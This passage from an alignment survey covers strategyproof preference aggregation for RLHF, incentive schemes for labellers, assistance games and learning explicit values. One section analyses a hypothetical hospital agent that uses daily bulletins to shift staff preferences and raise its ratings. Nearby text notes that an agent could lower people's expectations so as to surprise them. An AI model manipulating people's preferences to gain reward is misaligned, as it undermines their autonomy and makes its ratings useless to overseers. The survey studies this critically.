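Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. For ten labellers that is 10%. The proof gives each option a feature of its own, so that labellers can rank the options in any order and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. The method must then behave like a dictatorship. If the dictator values option x at 1 and option y at slightly less, while everyone else values y at 1 and x at almost nothing, the method picks x, for a total reward of about 1, when y would have given nearly k. The limit also holds for methods that use chance, which can mix dictatorships with choices between two fixed options.

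To do better, the researchers restrict the problem and use a median. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each labeller's data in the usual way. These are the maximum-likelihood estimates, or MLEs.
2. Mark out a range of weights around each estimate that the data could plausibly support.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, and repeat this for every combination of weights within those ranges.
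4. Choose the policy whose worst score across all these medians is highest.

The main assumption is that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best policy then pushes a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, so only the median's sign matters. A labeller who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, and can only lose by claiming to want less. If the algorithm had the exact weights that labellers report, it would be fully strategyproof. In practice it has to estimate them, and an estimation error can flip the median's sign, so a lie may sometimes help a little. With d features and n comparisons, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it.

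If everyone is truthful, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most roughly

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. Doubling their number therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term steady.

The assumptions are hard to satisfy. Features must be independent, which is rare in text, since adding detail to an answer usually makes it longer. Each labeller's comparisons must also be informative about every policy that a lie could produce, whereas ordinary RLHF theory needs good data only about the best policy. The first term in the formula further requires the median weight to approach the mean as labellers are added. In the proof, this is said to hold for any distribution of preferences without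 heavy tails, but it is false for some of them. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many labellers there are. The algorithm would then minimise a feature that it should maximise. The work is purely theoretical and does not test the algorithm on real labels.

### Voting on each question, and who gets asked

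In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study which ways of combining reported preferences are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. One is voting by issues, which counts only which answer each person prefers in each pair the model will face. Extra votes for an answer never make the model less likely to give it. Exaggerating doesn't help, because the most a person can do is vote for their preferred answer. A special case is random dictatorship, which draws a person at random for each question and answers as that person would. A single trained model can reproduce the same average results, either exactly or to any desired accuracy.

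Ordinary RLHF also becomes strategyproof in this framework if people always choose the answer they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses, with some randomness, between the same kinds of pairs that people labelled. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead consider a policy that always picks the highest-scoring option, so a small exaggeration can change which option it picks. The incentive to exaggerate also returns if labels are noisy. Someone who slightly prefers an answer might truthfully choose it 60% of the time, but would gain by choosing it every time.

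Random dictatorship can lose an unlimited amount of welfare in the worst case, when a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones. The loss was limited on four real datasets, including one of 2,387 people's judgements of language model responses, but the calculations assumed that everyone had reported truthfully. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee, which limits but doesn't eliminate what a group can gain by misreporting.

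Even a strategyproof rule leaves power with whoever decides which people judge which items. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated an organiser who uses people's past judgements to assign them new items. Each of 104 people judged three chatbot responses, and each response had three judges with a fixed gender mix. In one split of the data, models trained on assignments that ignored past judgements flagged 15.6% of new responses as unsafe. When the organiser chose assignments to raise that figure, it reached 72.4%, although every label was a real, unaltered judgement. In another split, it rose only from 0% to 5%. In a second task, where people rated hazards in road videos, the organiser could push scores up or down. Fixing some of those assignments by a rule that ignored past judgements reduced the organiser's influence.

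### Paying for truthful labels

Payments can make honesty worthwhile where the aggregation rule alone does not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals based on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their report causes to others. In the earlier example, Ana's lie raises her reward from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers Ben's by 0.5. She would have to pay that 0.5, leaving her with 0.25, whereas if she told the truth she would keep 0.5 and pay nothing. But the developer would have to charge labellers and express their rewards in money. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

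Peer prediction pays labellers according to how their reports relate to other people's, so nobody needs to know the right answer. A simple version pays for agreement, on the theory that a person who finds an answer better should expect others to find it better too. But everyone could collect the full payment by always choosing the answer on the left. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) addresses this with bonuses and penalties for comparisons, and each person has to judge only one pair. A person who lies while everyone else is honest expects to earn less, and honesty pays the most of any equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy.

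Most such guarantees concern the average payment, but a worker who needs to reach a bonus threshold cares about the chance of reaching it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) therefore requires honesty to give at least as good a chance as dishonesty of reaching every payment level. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) proves that, under standard models of how rankings vary, this property holds for a scheme that pays two people more when their rankings put more pairs in the same order.

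These schemes depend on what labellers believe about one another. They usually assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that it isn't needed if the pool of participants is large and diverse. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a proof that a scheme which asks people only for an answer can't make honesty the strictly best strategy if they may hold any beliefs.

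When raters disagree about values, paying them simply for agreement would reward some of them for lying. One of the 45 raters who prefer B to A, for example, would match a random peer more often by claiming to prefer A. Peer prediction also assumes that raters want to earn as much as possible, but someone who cares how the model behaves may accept a smaller payment in return for influence over it.

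Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, adjust workers' influence instead of their pay. Their platform asks workers about facts such as traffic congestion, later checks the answers against road sensors, and gives more weight to workers who were accurate. They prove that workers do best by being truthful and that the average loss, compared with relying on the most accurate worker, shrinks towards zero over time. Taking the median answer doesn't achieve this, because it never gives full credit to the most accurate worker. However, their method needs facts to check answers against, so it can't be applied to questions such as whether a robot ought to stop for a trolley.

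### Whether labellers would manipulate

Strategic labelling matters only if labellers know enough to manipulate the result and care enough to try. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested this with 144 people, mostly undergraduates, in committees of three that used Borda count to choose among four options. Each member's payment depended on the winner, and one member of each committee received information about the other two. When these informed members knew only what the others wanted, 11% manipulated the vote to get their favourite in one version of the experiment and 17% in another. When they also saw the others' votes, 50% and 52% of those who could gain by manipulating did so. Many of those who did not see the votes ranked their second choice first, to avoid a worse result.

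Labellers on a large project usually do not know what the others want or how they have voted, which suggests that few would manipulate the result successfully. However, participants in the experiment stood to gain only about €1.50 from a successful manipulation.

Puppe and Rollmann compared means and medians in an experiment where 120 people divided a budget in groups of five. Under the mean, participants tended to vote for extremes when they could easily see that this would benefit them. Under a rescaled median, they voted truthfully more often, but many still misreported their preferences when it made no difference to the result. When one participant could have gained by misreporting under the median, nobody worked out how.

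Evidence from paid annotators is less direct. Hao and Duan cite research in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lied on screening questions to get better-paid work. Their motive was money, and none of these studies observed annotators or users misreporting preferences to steer a model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that work on incentives for labelling typically assumes the annotators are contracted professionals. Ordinary users may have a stronger motive to misreport, because they will use the resulting model.

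Many labellers may have no firm preference that they could misreport. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an answer on the spot. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Careless or unstable labels therefore seem a more pressing problem than strategic ones for general-purpose chatbots with many anonymous raters.

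Manipulation is more plausible when a few people share a system, know its rule and have a lot at stake, as the hospital staff do. It may also become more common if software agents report preferences on people's behalf, since an agent could search for the profitable misreports that Puppe and Rollmann's participants missed.

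## The human as a participant who also learns and changes

In the standard approach, people supply labels from outside the system. But a labeller can misreport to steer the model, and someone who works next to a robot every day has an even more active role. They can show the robot what they want, correct it and change their mind. Assistance games include the human as a player whose goal the agent has to discover. Some newer proposals also let a person's trust, expectations and values change in response to what the agent does.

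### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning works out a person's reward from their behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in using this method for alignment. First, a robot that adopts the reward of someone making coffee would want coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people act as they would if no robot were learning from them, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good learner would ask what the buttons do.

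An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a Markov game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a fixed parameter, θ, which describes what the human wants. At the start, both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human knows the actual value. At every step, both see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did.

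The human has reason to teach and the robot to learn, even though the reward doesn't explicitly include either, because both get more reward once the robot knows what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, which is the probability it gives to each possible value. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent that can't see everything that matters. POMDPs are hard to solve, but much easier than general cooperative games with hidden information.

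### Why an expert is not always the best teacher

The paper's main example is about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. It watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, which makes a staple seem worth three times as much as a paperclip, so the robot makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they are equally valuable and makes 50 of each.

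| The human makes | Worth to the human | The robot then makes | Worth to the human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 staple and 1 paperclip | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from the robot's work. The same reasoning applies when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, or 11% of the possible values. For the other 89%, the expert's choice also teaches the robot best. The theorem is only that in some games an expert demonstration is not the human's best response.

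Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid from one demonstration, with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The expert demonstration went straight to the best location and stayed there. The teaching demonstration passed through other good areas too, and robots performed better after learning from it. An algorithm produced both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way.

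A robot therefore needs to know how the human chooses actions. In the example, one staple and one paperclip mean that θ is exactly 0.5 if the human acts as an expert, but only that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554 if the human is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the human's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The optimal solution assumes that both players have agreed on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people.

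In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) present algorithms for a human and an assistant who both learn over many rounds. The algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks towards zero. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too, and the assistant sees the reward after each round. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) report experiments in which a helper's algorithm converged by observing only the other party's actions.

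### Several principals

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the framework to a robot that acts for several people, called principals, and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each principal cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and a principal can use a demonstration to sway the robot in their favour. The impossibility theorem on misreporting applies to demonstrations as well as votes. The paper also shows that a computer can quickly work out the most profitable misleading demonstration against a common learning method. That method imitates the average of what people demonstrate, so principals can gain by exaggerating, just as they can when a group takes the mean of its members' stated preferences.

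Honest demonstrations can fail as well. Suppose two people value three options like this:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

B has the highest total, but it is nobody's favourite, so the robot sees only demonstrations of A and C. In an earlier paper of the same name, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) found that if a single principal always demonstrates their best option, a robot that watches and then commits to an option loses nothing. With several principals, the loss grows in proportion to time for some preferences.

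The later paper's remedy for dishonesty is a *collegial* mechanism, in which people demonstrate by doing real work that has consequences for them. Let β be the weight a person puts on their own demonstration compared with the robot's later action. In the table, the first person loses at least 0.2β by demonstrating anything other than A and can gain at most 0.6 by misleading the robot, so once β exceeds 3, honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do. Smaller weights also help. When three people vote on three options, a voter has reason to respond strategically under a third of possible preferences if demonstrations have no consequences, but under only one ninth if the demonstration matters as much as the result.

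The weight needed can be large, however. In a simulated grid, the strategic principal became honest only when β was above 100. In 2016, pranksters taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist comments within a day. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where they face consequences for such comments. But people also hide sincere opinions at work because they fear their employer. The mechanism requires the consequences to depend on the same preferences that the robot is trying to learn, and punishment by an employer is a different kind of consequence.

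Even if people chose honestly, their choices wouldn't reveal option B. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot work with each person in turn and carry out an option only the first time that person chooses it. Impatient people will then go through the options from best to worst, which reveals their whole ranking. The robot gives an option one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third for each third place. It then picks at random, half the time with equal chances and half the time in proportion to the points. In the example, it would choose B only about 30% of the time. However, the mechanism has a worst-case limit on lost welfare, which grows with the number of options but not with the number of people.

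### From office supplies to Minecraft

Early experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400. An assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see a blueprint of the house. They both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

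A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could teach it to stop the human from building. Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the hidden house and the person's next move, and a search method adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan.

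The assistant trained with a simulated builder, which combined planning with imitation of five recorded people. This builder needed 245 actions on average when working alone. With the AssistanceZero assistant, it needed 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house. With an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper, it needed 241, and the assistant built only 3%.

Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each built a house once for practice, then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. For helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections, removing the other wrong blocks after a person had removed one or two.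 We can't conclude from this study that assistance games beat RLHF, because the imitation-trained assistant corresponds only to RLHF's first stage. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to say whether one step left was better than one step up.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also applies an assistance game to language models, using it to decide whether an assistant should ask a question or act on an ambiguous request. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists possible meanings, estimates how likely each is, and simulates the results of asking and of acting. Suppose one meaning is 60% likely and another 40%, success is worth 1, and each reply the user has to give subtracts 0.1. If the assistant has only one attempt, acting is worth 0.6 and asking first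 is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a harmless mistake, acting first is worth 0.96, because a correction is needed only 40% of the time.

REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences on a test of household tasks, compared with 44% for a model specially trained in when to ask questions. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason. A language model simulated all the users, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one in the test.

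### Alignment in both directions

In all these games the human may teach the agent, but the agent's actions never change what the human wants. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that AI systems must allow for changing values, because values and behaviour shape each other. For example, as people become more concerned about sustainability, a system aligned with their earlier priorities becomes misaligned even though the system itself hasn't changed.

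Some researchers have studied mutual adaptation as a coordination problem. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play a cooperative cooking game with partners that adapt. They found that these agents worked better with new adaptive partners than agents trained with standard methods did. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) report 85.5% success on a navigation task with mutual adaptation and 70.3% without it. Both results measure success at a task the partners already share, so they don't show what happens when a partner's values change.

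Coadaptive Value Alignment (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) includes the changing human in the agent's decision problem. The state consists of the task, which the agent can see, and the person's internal state, such as trust, comfort and expectations. The agent estimates the internal state from cues such as speech, posture and facial expression. It also models how its actions, including doing nothing, will change that state. The reward has one component for task progress and another for the person's satisfaction. A delivery robot that startles a nurse might therefore slow down to rebuild trust, even if that makes the delivery late.

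The rule that assigns rewards is fixed, but satisfaction depends on the person's internal state, so the agent can raise its reward by changing the person. Tsoi and colleagues warn that the loop can reinforce undesired behaviour as well as improve it. The underlying problem, which they call *influential inseparability*, is that an agent can use the same means to influence someone for better or worse. In their account, satisfaction depends partly on whether results exceed expectations, and they suggest that an agent might sometimes aim to surprise people who expect little. An agent could also produce such surprises by first lowering people's expectations.

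The evidence so far is a pilot study. Students steered a four-legged robot around obstacles after being told to do so either competently or incompetently. Competence ratings from observers who did not know the instructions correlated with those instructions at 0.69, and ratings from the students who were steering correlated at 0.78. This supports the premise that a robot's movements affect what people think of it. The pilot had no agent that estimated or managed anyone's internal state, and it did not measure changes in values.

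### Value-norm equilibrium

In a group, people's values can also drift away from the rules. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, consider organisations in which each member consists of a principal and the agent that acts for them. Such a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that members can follow the norms while acting on their values. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, this doesn't depend on whether anyone could gain by changing their policy.

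Suppose everyone who uses the hospital's robots ranks patient safety above speed, and the norm is that robots stop for trolleys. The system is in equilibrium. The hospital then starts emergency blood deliveries, and the staff who join to run them rank speed first. Their robots must now either break the norm or act against the new staff's values. The system is no longer in equilibrium, even though neither the norm nor the original staff's values have changed. Staff departures and outside events can have the same effect. For example, a vaccination rule that made sense during a pandemic may conflict with people's values once the pandemic is over.

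Ajmeri and colleagues describe two ways to restore equilibrium. The organisation can revise the norm, for instance by letting robots with blood on board pass trolleys slowly. Members can also reflect on their values and may change how they rank them. If norms and values adapt too slowly, they stop fitting the circumstances, and if they change too quickly, people can't coordinate. Agreement need not be perfect, since near-equilibrium can be enough and some disobedience may be useful.

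This is a research agenda with no experiment behind it, and nobody can yet measure how close a system is to equilibrium, which would require representing values and norms in comparable terms. Compliance rates are not a substitute, because they don't show whether members agree with a norm or fear the penalty. Ajmeri and colleagues also expect tipping points, at which a shift in values forces a change in norms or a norm permanently changes values, but no one has worked out where they lie.

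### An agent that changes what people want

Suppose hospital staff rate slow robots 8 out of 10 and fast robots 3. The agent that runs the robots also sends staff a daily bulletin. After a month of bulletins about late deliveries, the staff rate slow robots 4 and fast robots 9.

| | Slow robots, no campaign | Fast robots after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by the staff's original preferences | 8 | 3 |
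| Rating by their preferences at the time | 8 | 9 |

An agent that maximises current ratings will run the campaign and speed up the robots. A developer who measures alignment by surveying staff will see the score rise from 8 to 9. The bulletins may have been accurate and the staff's answers are sincere, so a check for false statements or strategic labels would find nothing wrong.

The original assistance game rules this out because it assumes that θ never changes. If θ stands for the original preferences, the campaign and fast robots earn the agent 3 instead of 8. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant in an assistance game gains nothing by deceiving the user, because its reward depends on the user's true goal and not on their approval. This works in Minecraft because the developers chose the goal and a program can count the correct blocks. What hospital staff want is not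 recorded in this way, so the agent has to infer it from behaviour that its own bulletins affect. If the agent assumes θ is fixed, it could take the new ratings as evidence that staff had preferred fast robots all along.

Letting θ change means deciding which version the agent should serve. If it serves the original preferences, it gains nothing from the campaign, but staff who learn from experience that fast robots are safe will still get slow ones. If it serves current preferences, it gains from the campaign. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to differ from round to round, but require the whole sequence to be fixed before the game starts, so nothing the assistant does can affect it. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist if an adversary can choose preferences in response to earlier rounds. Staff who respond to bulletins aren't adversaries, so the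 limits may be less severe for them, but the 63% guarantee no longer applies. The mechanisms for several principals also take preferences as fixed. They discourage people from misleading the robot, but don't protect people from being misled by it.

Coadaptive Value Alignment permits the campaign, since the agent's purpose includes shaping the person's internal state. Tsoi and colleagues reply that agents influence people whether or not designers model that influence, and that safeguards are possible only once it is explicit. They are probably right that ignoring the influence doesn't prevent it, because an agent could discover by trial and error that bulletins raise ratings. But the agent can also use the designer's model to plan its influence. They suggest limiting how quickly an agent may change someone's trust, though this might only make the campaign take longer, or penalising a loss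 of autonomy. They leave both to future work.

Value-norm equilibrium doesn't exclude it either. If the hospital had a norm requiring fast robots, the campaign would bring the staff's values into line with it, and the system would be in equilibrium. Ajmeri and colleagues include influencing members' values in their proposed method. They want reflection to be transparent and to respect autonomy and pluralism, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't include these conditions on the process.

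To rule out the campaign while still allowing people's preferences to change, a framework would need a standard for which changes are legitimate. One possible standard is whether staff would still accept their new preference after learning how and why the agent produced it. None of these frameworks includes such a test. A hospital could at least detect the influence by withholding the bulletins from randomly chosen wards and comparing the ratings.

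## Learning explicit values and the weight each agent gives them

In the hospital example, a month of bulletins raised the staff's rating of fast robots from 3 to 9. The ratings don't show whether the staff now care more about speed or believe that fast robots are safer than they had thought. Reward models have the same limitation, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the meaning of each value separately from the weight each agent gives it. Software acting for someone could then explain a choice in terms of those values and adapt to another person by changing the weights.

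### From named values to a choice

The model starts from a list of values that matter in some domain, which somebody has to draw up beforehand. Each value has a *value grounding*, a function that measures how far an option promotes it in that domain. An agent's *value system* is its ranking of the options after weighing these measurements against one another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the ranking follows a weighted sum:

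score for agent j = w₁ · (score on value 1) + w₂ · (score on value 2) + …

All agents share the groundings, but each has its own non-negative weights. A Markov decision process models decisions over time, and its reward is a vector with one number per value. A trajectory's score on a value is the sum of that value's rewards over all steps.

The paper illustrates this with a driver choosing between two routes. Efficiency is negative travel time and sustainability is negative fuel use, so scores closer to zero are better.

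| | City centre | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Sustainability | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Total with weights 2 and 1 | −5.6 | −5.4 |
| Total with weights 3 and 1 | −7.4 | −7.5 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the highway, although the city centre is faster. The highway scores 0.3 lower than the city centre on efficiency but 0.8 higher on sustainability, so the driver would choose the city centre only if efficiency weighed more than about 2.67 times (0.8/0.3) as much as sustainability.

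The answer also depends on the units. If the times are in hours, converting them to minutes gives −108 and −126, and the same weights of 2 and 1 then produce totals of −218 for the city centre and −253.2 for the highway. The driver now appears to prefer the city centre, although neither the routes nor the weights have changed. To describe the original driver, the weight on efficiency would have to fall from 2 to 1/30. "Efficiency counts double" is therefore meaningful only when the units are stated, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights need careful interpretation. Rescaling every value to a common range makes the numbers easier to compare, but the weights still depend on the range chosen.

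### Two learning steps

The method learns the groundings first. Experts compare two trajectories on one value at a time, for example by saying which route is more sustainable. They also rate how much better it is, as a number between 0 and 1. The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert score gaps into these numbers, but treats the result as the strength of a preference rather than the probability of a choice. For the city centre against the highway, the labels would be 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. Inverting the formula gives the score gaps in the table, 0.3 and −0.8.

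The strength of each preference matters because the next step adds the values together. If experts said only that the city centre was more efficient and less sustainable, a gap of 3 on efficiency would fit their answers as well as a gap of 0.3. With a gap of 3, the driver with weights 2 and 1 would choose the city centre. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, with exact strengths, the learned scores differ from the true ones by at most a constant for each value, which doesn't change any ranking. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true grounding, that training finds the best fit, and that a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories.

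People can't reliably produce labels such as 0.57, so the paper suggests having them rate each trajectory on a scale and using a formula to convert the ratings into labels. The scale would then set the units, so using a ten-point scale for efficiency and a five-point scale for sustainability could roughly double efficiency's influence on the total.

The method then infers each agent's weights from its behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm guesses the weights, works out the policy that would follow from them, and counts how often that policy takes each action in each state. It compares these counts with what the agent did, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. For example, if a driver uses highways more often than predicted, the algorithm gives more weight to the values that highways serve. Behaviour alone would be a poor basis for learning the groundings,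 because someone who always takes the best of three routes never reveals how the other two compare.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps in two simulations. Programs supplied all the expert labels and all the behaviour, so no person took part.

In the firefighter simulation, an agent chooses among seven actions in a burning high-rise with 1,200 possible states. The two values are *professionalism* (following good practice) and *proximity* (saving lives even at great personal risk). Evacuating people from a severe fire, for example, scores well on proximity but may score badly on professionalism. The researchers trained a neural network for each value on 10,000 labelled pairs of trajectories. They compared the learned groundings with the true ones on 1,000 random pairs under six sets of weights. On average, the two agreed on which trajectory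 was better at least 98.7% of the time.

The algorithm then used the behaviour of six simulated firefighters, whose weights ranged from all proximity to all professionalism, and recovered their weights to within about 0.002. However, it received each firefighter's exact policy instead of a sample of actions, so this is the accuracy to expect with unlimited observations of a perfectly consistent agent.

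The road simulation uses 714 road segments from Shanghai. Ten simulated drivers weigh fuel use, travel time and comfort, which is lower on faster roads. The networks learned these simpler groundings almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons, and the inferred weights reproduced every driver's routes exactly, apart from ties. But the weights themselves were sometimes wrong, as with this driver:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
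|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inferred weight | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Faster roads in the simulation tend to save fuel as well as time, so several combinations of weights lead to the same routes. Watching the driver for longer would not show which combination is right, since the algorithm already had the complete policy. The inferred weights still picked the driver's preferred route in 95% of random pairs, which may be enough for a navigation system. But anyone who read the weights would conclude that the driver cares about sustainability, and predictions could fail in a city where the fastest roads use the most fuel. Matching someone's behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate account of their values, and providing that account is supposed to be this approach's main advantage over an ordinary reward model.

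### From one agent to a society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to groups. The method learns one shared grounding for each value and sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights. The sorting works as in MaxMin-RLHF, but these clusters differ only in their weights, so one can compare them value by value.

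The search uses three measures. *Coherence* is how well the shared groundings match people's own judgements about each value. *Representativeness* is the average share of a person's choices that their cluster's weights predict. *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar clusters disagree, so it penalizes near-duplicate clusters. The algorithm prioritizes coherence, then balances the other two.

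This study used real choices. In a Swiss dataset, 388 rail travellers had each chosen between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that travellers cared about time, cost and comfort, and they generated the labels for the groundings themselves. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. One set of weights for everybody predicted 80.7% of choices, and three clusters predicted 84.5%. Averaged over ten runs, the clusters were:

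| Main value | Travellers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |

Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers were twice as common in the cost cluster as in the whole sample. The algorithm had no information about trip purpose, so these patterns suggest that the clusters capture real differences.

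The large weight on comfort is harder to trust. In 28% of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so the researchers let the model learn which to count as more comfortable. With a single set of weights, almost all the weight went to comfort, and the researchers suspect that this freedom was the reason. If so, the comfort measure may partly reflect whatever else led people to choose a route. The study also can't show whether travellers share an idea of comfort, because the researchers didn't ask them.

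In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to decisions over time and also learned a policy for each cluster. They returned to simulated people, with 15 agents in a smaller firefighter simulation and 28 in one where getting a car to its destination can conflict with safety and comfort. Their algorithm starts from a fixed set of comparisons, then keeps asking agents about trajectories that its current policies produce. It predicted 96.8% of preferences in the firefighter simulation and 90.8% in the car simulation, compared with 91.5% and 77.1% for an earlier version that used only the fixed comparisons.

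The gap between the resulting policies was far larger than the gap between these percentages. In the firefighter simulation, an agent using the clusters' policies instead of the best ones could lose at most 0.17 in weighted reward with continued questions, and at most 46.7 without them. The reward learned without continued questions predicted 91.5% of preferences but produced useless policies, because it gave wrong scores to behaviour outside the original comparisons.

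However, continued questioning takes a lot of time. At the published settings, each simulated firefighter compares roughly 88,000 pairs of trajectories and makes three judgements per pair. A person who took four seconds per judgement, as RLHF contractors have done with short video clips, would need almost 300 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications require fewer questions. Even after clustering, people who must share one outcome need a rule for pooling their rankings.

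### Designing rewards for ethical behaviour

A related line of research starts from a moral value and looks for a reward that will make agents respect it, instead of inferring values from people. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, developed this approach for a single agent with a task of its own. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the combined reward as

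task reward + wₑ · (penalties for violations + rewards for praiseworthy acts)

The designer needs a weight wₑ large enough that every optimal policy is ethical, but small enough to interfere as little as possible with learning the task. Suppose a hospital robot has three possible policies:

| Policy | Task | Ethics | Total at wₑ = 1.8 | Total at wₑ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop for trolleys | 10 | −2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
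| Stop only in narrow corridors | 9 | −1 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Always stop | 7 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

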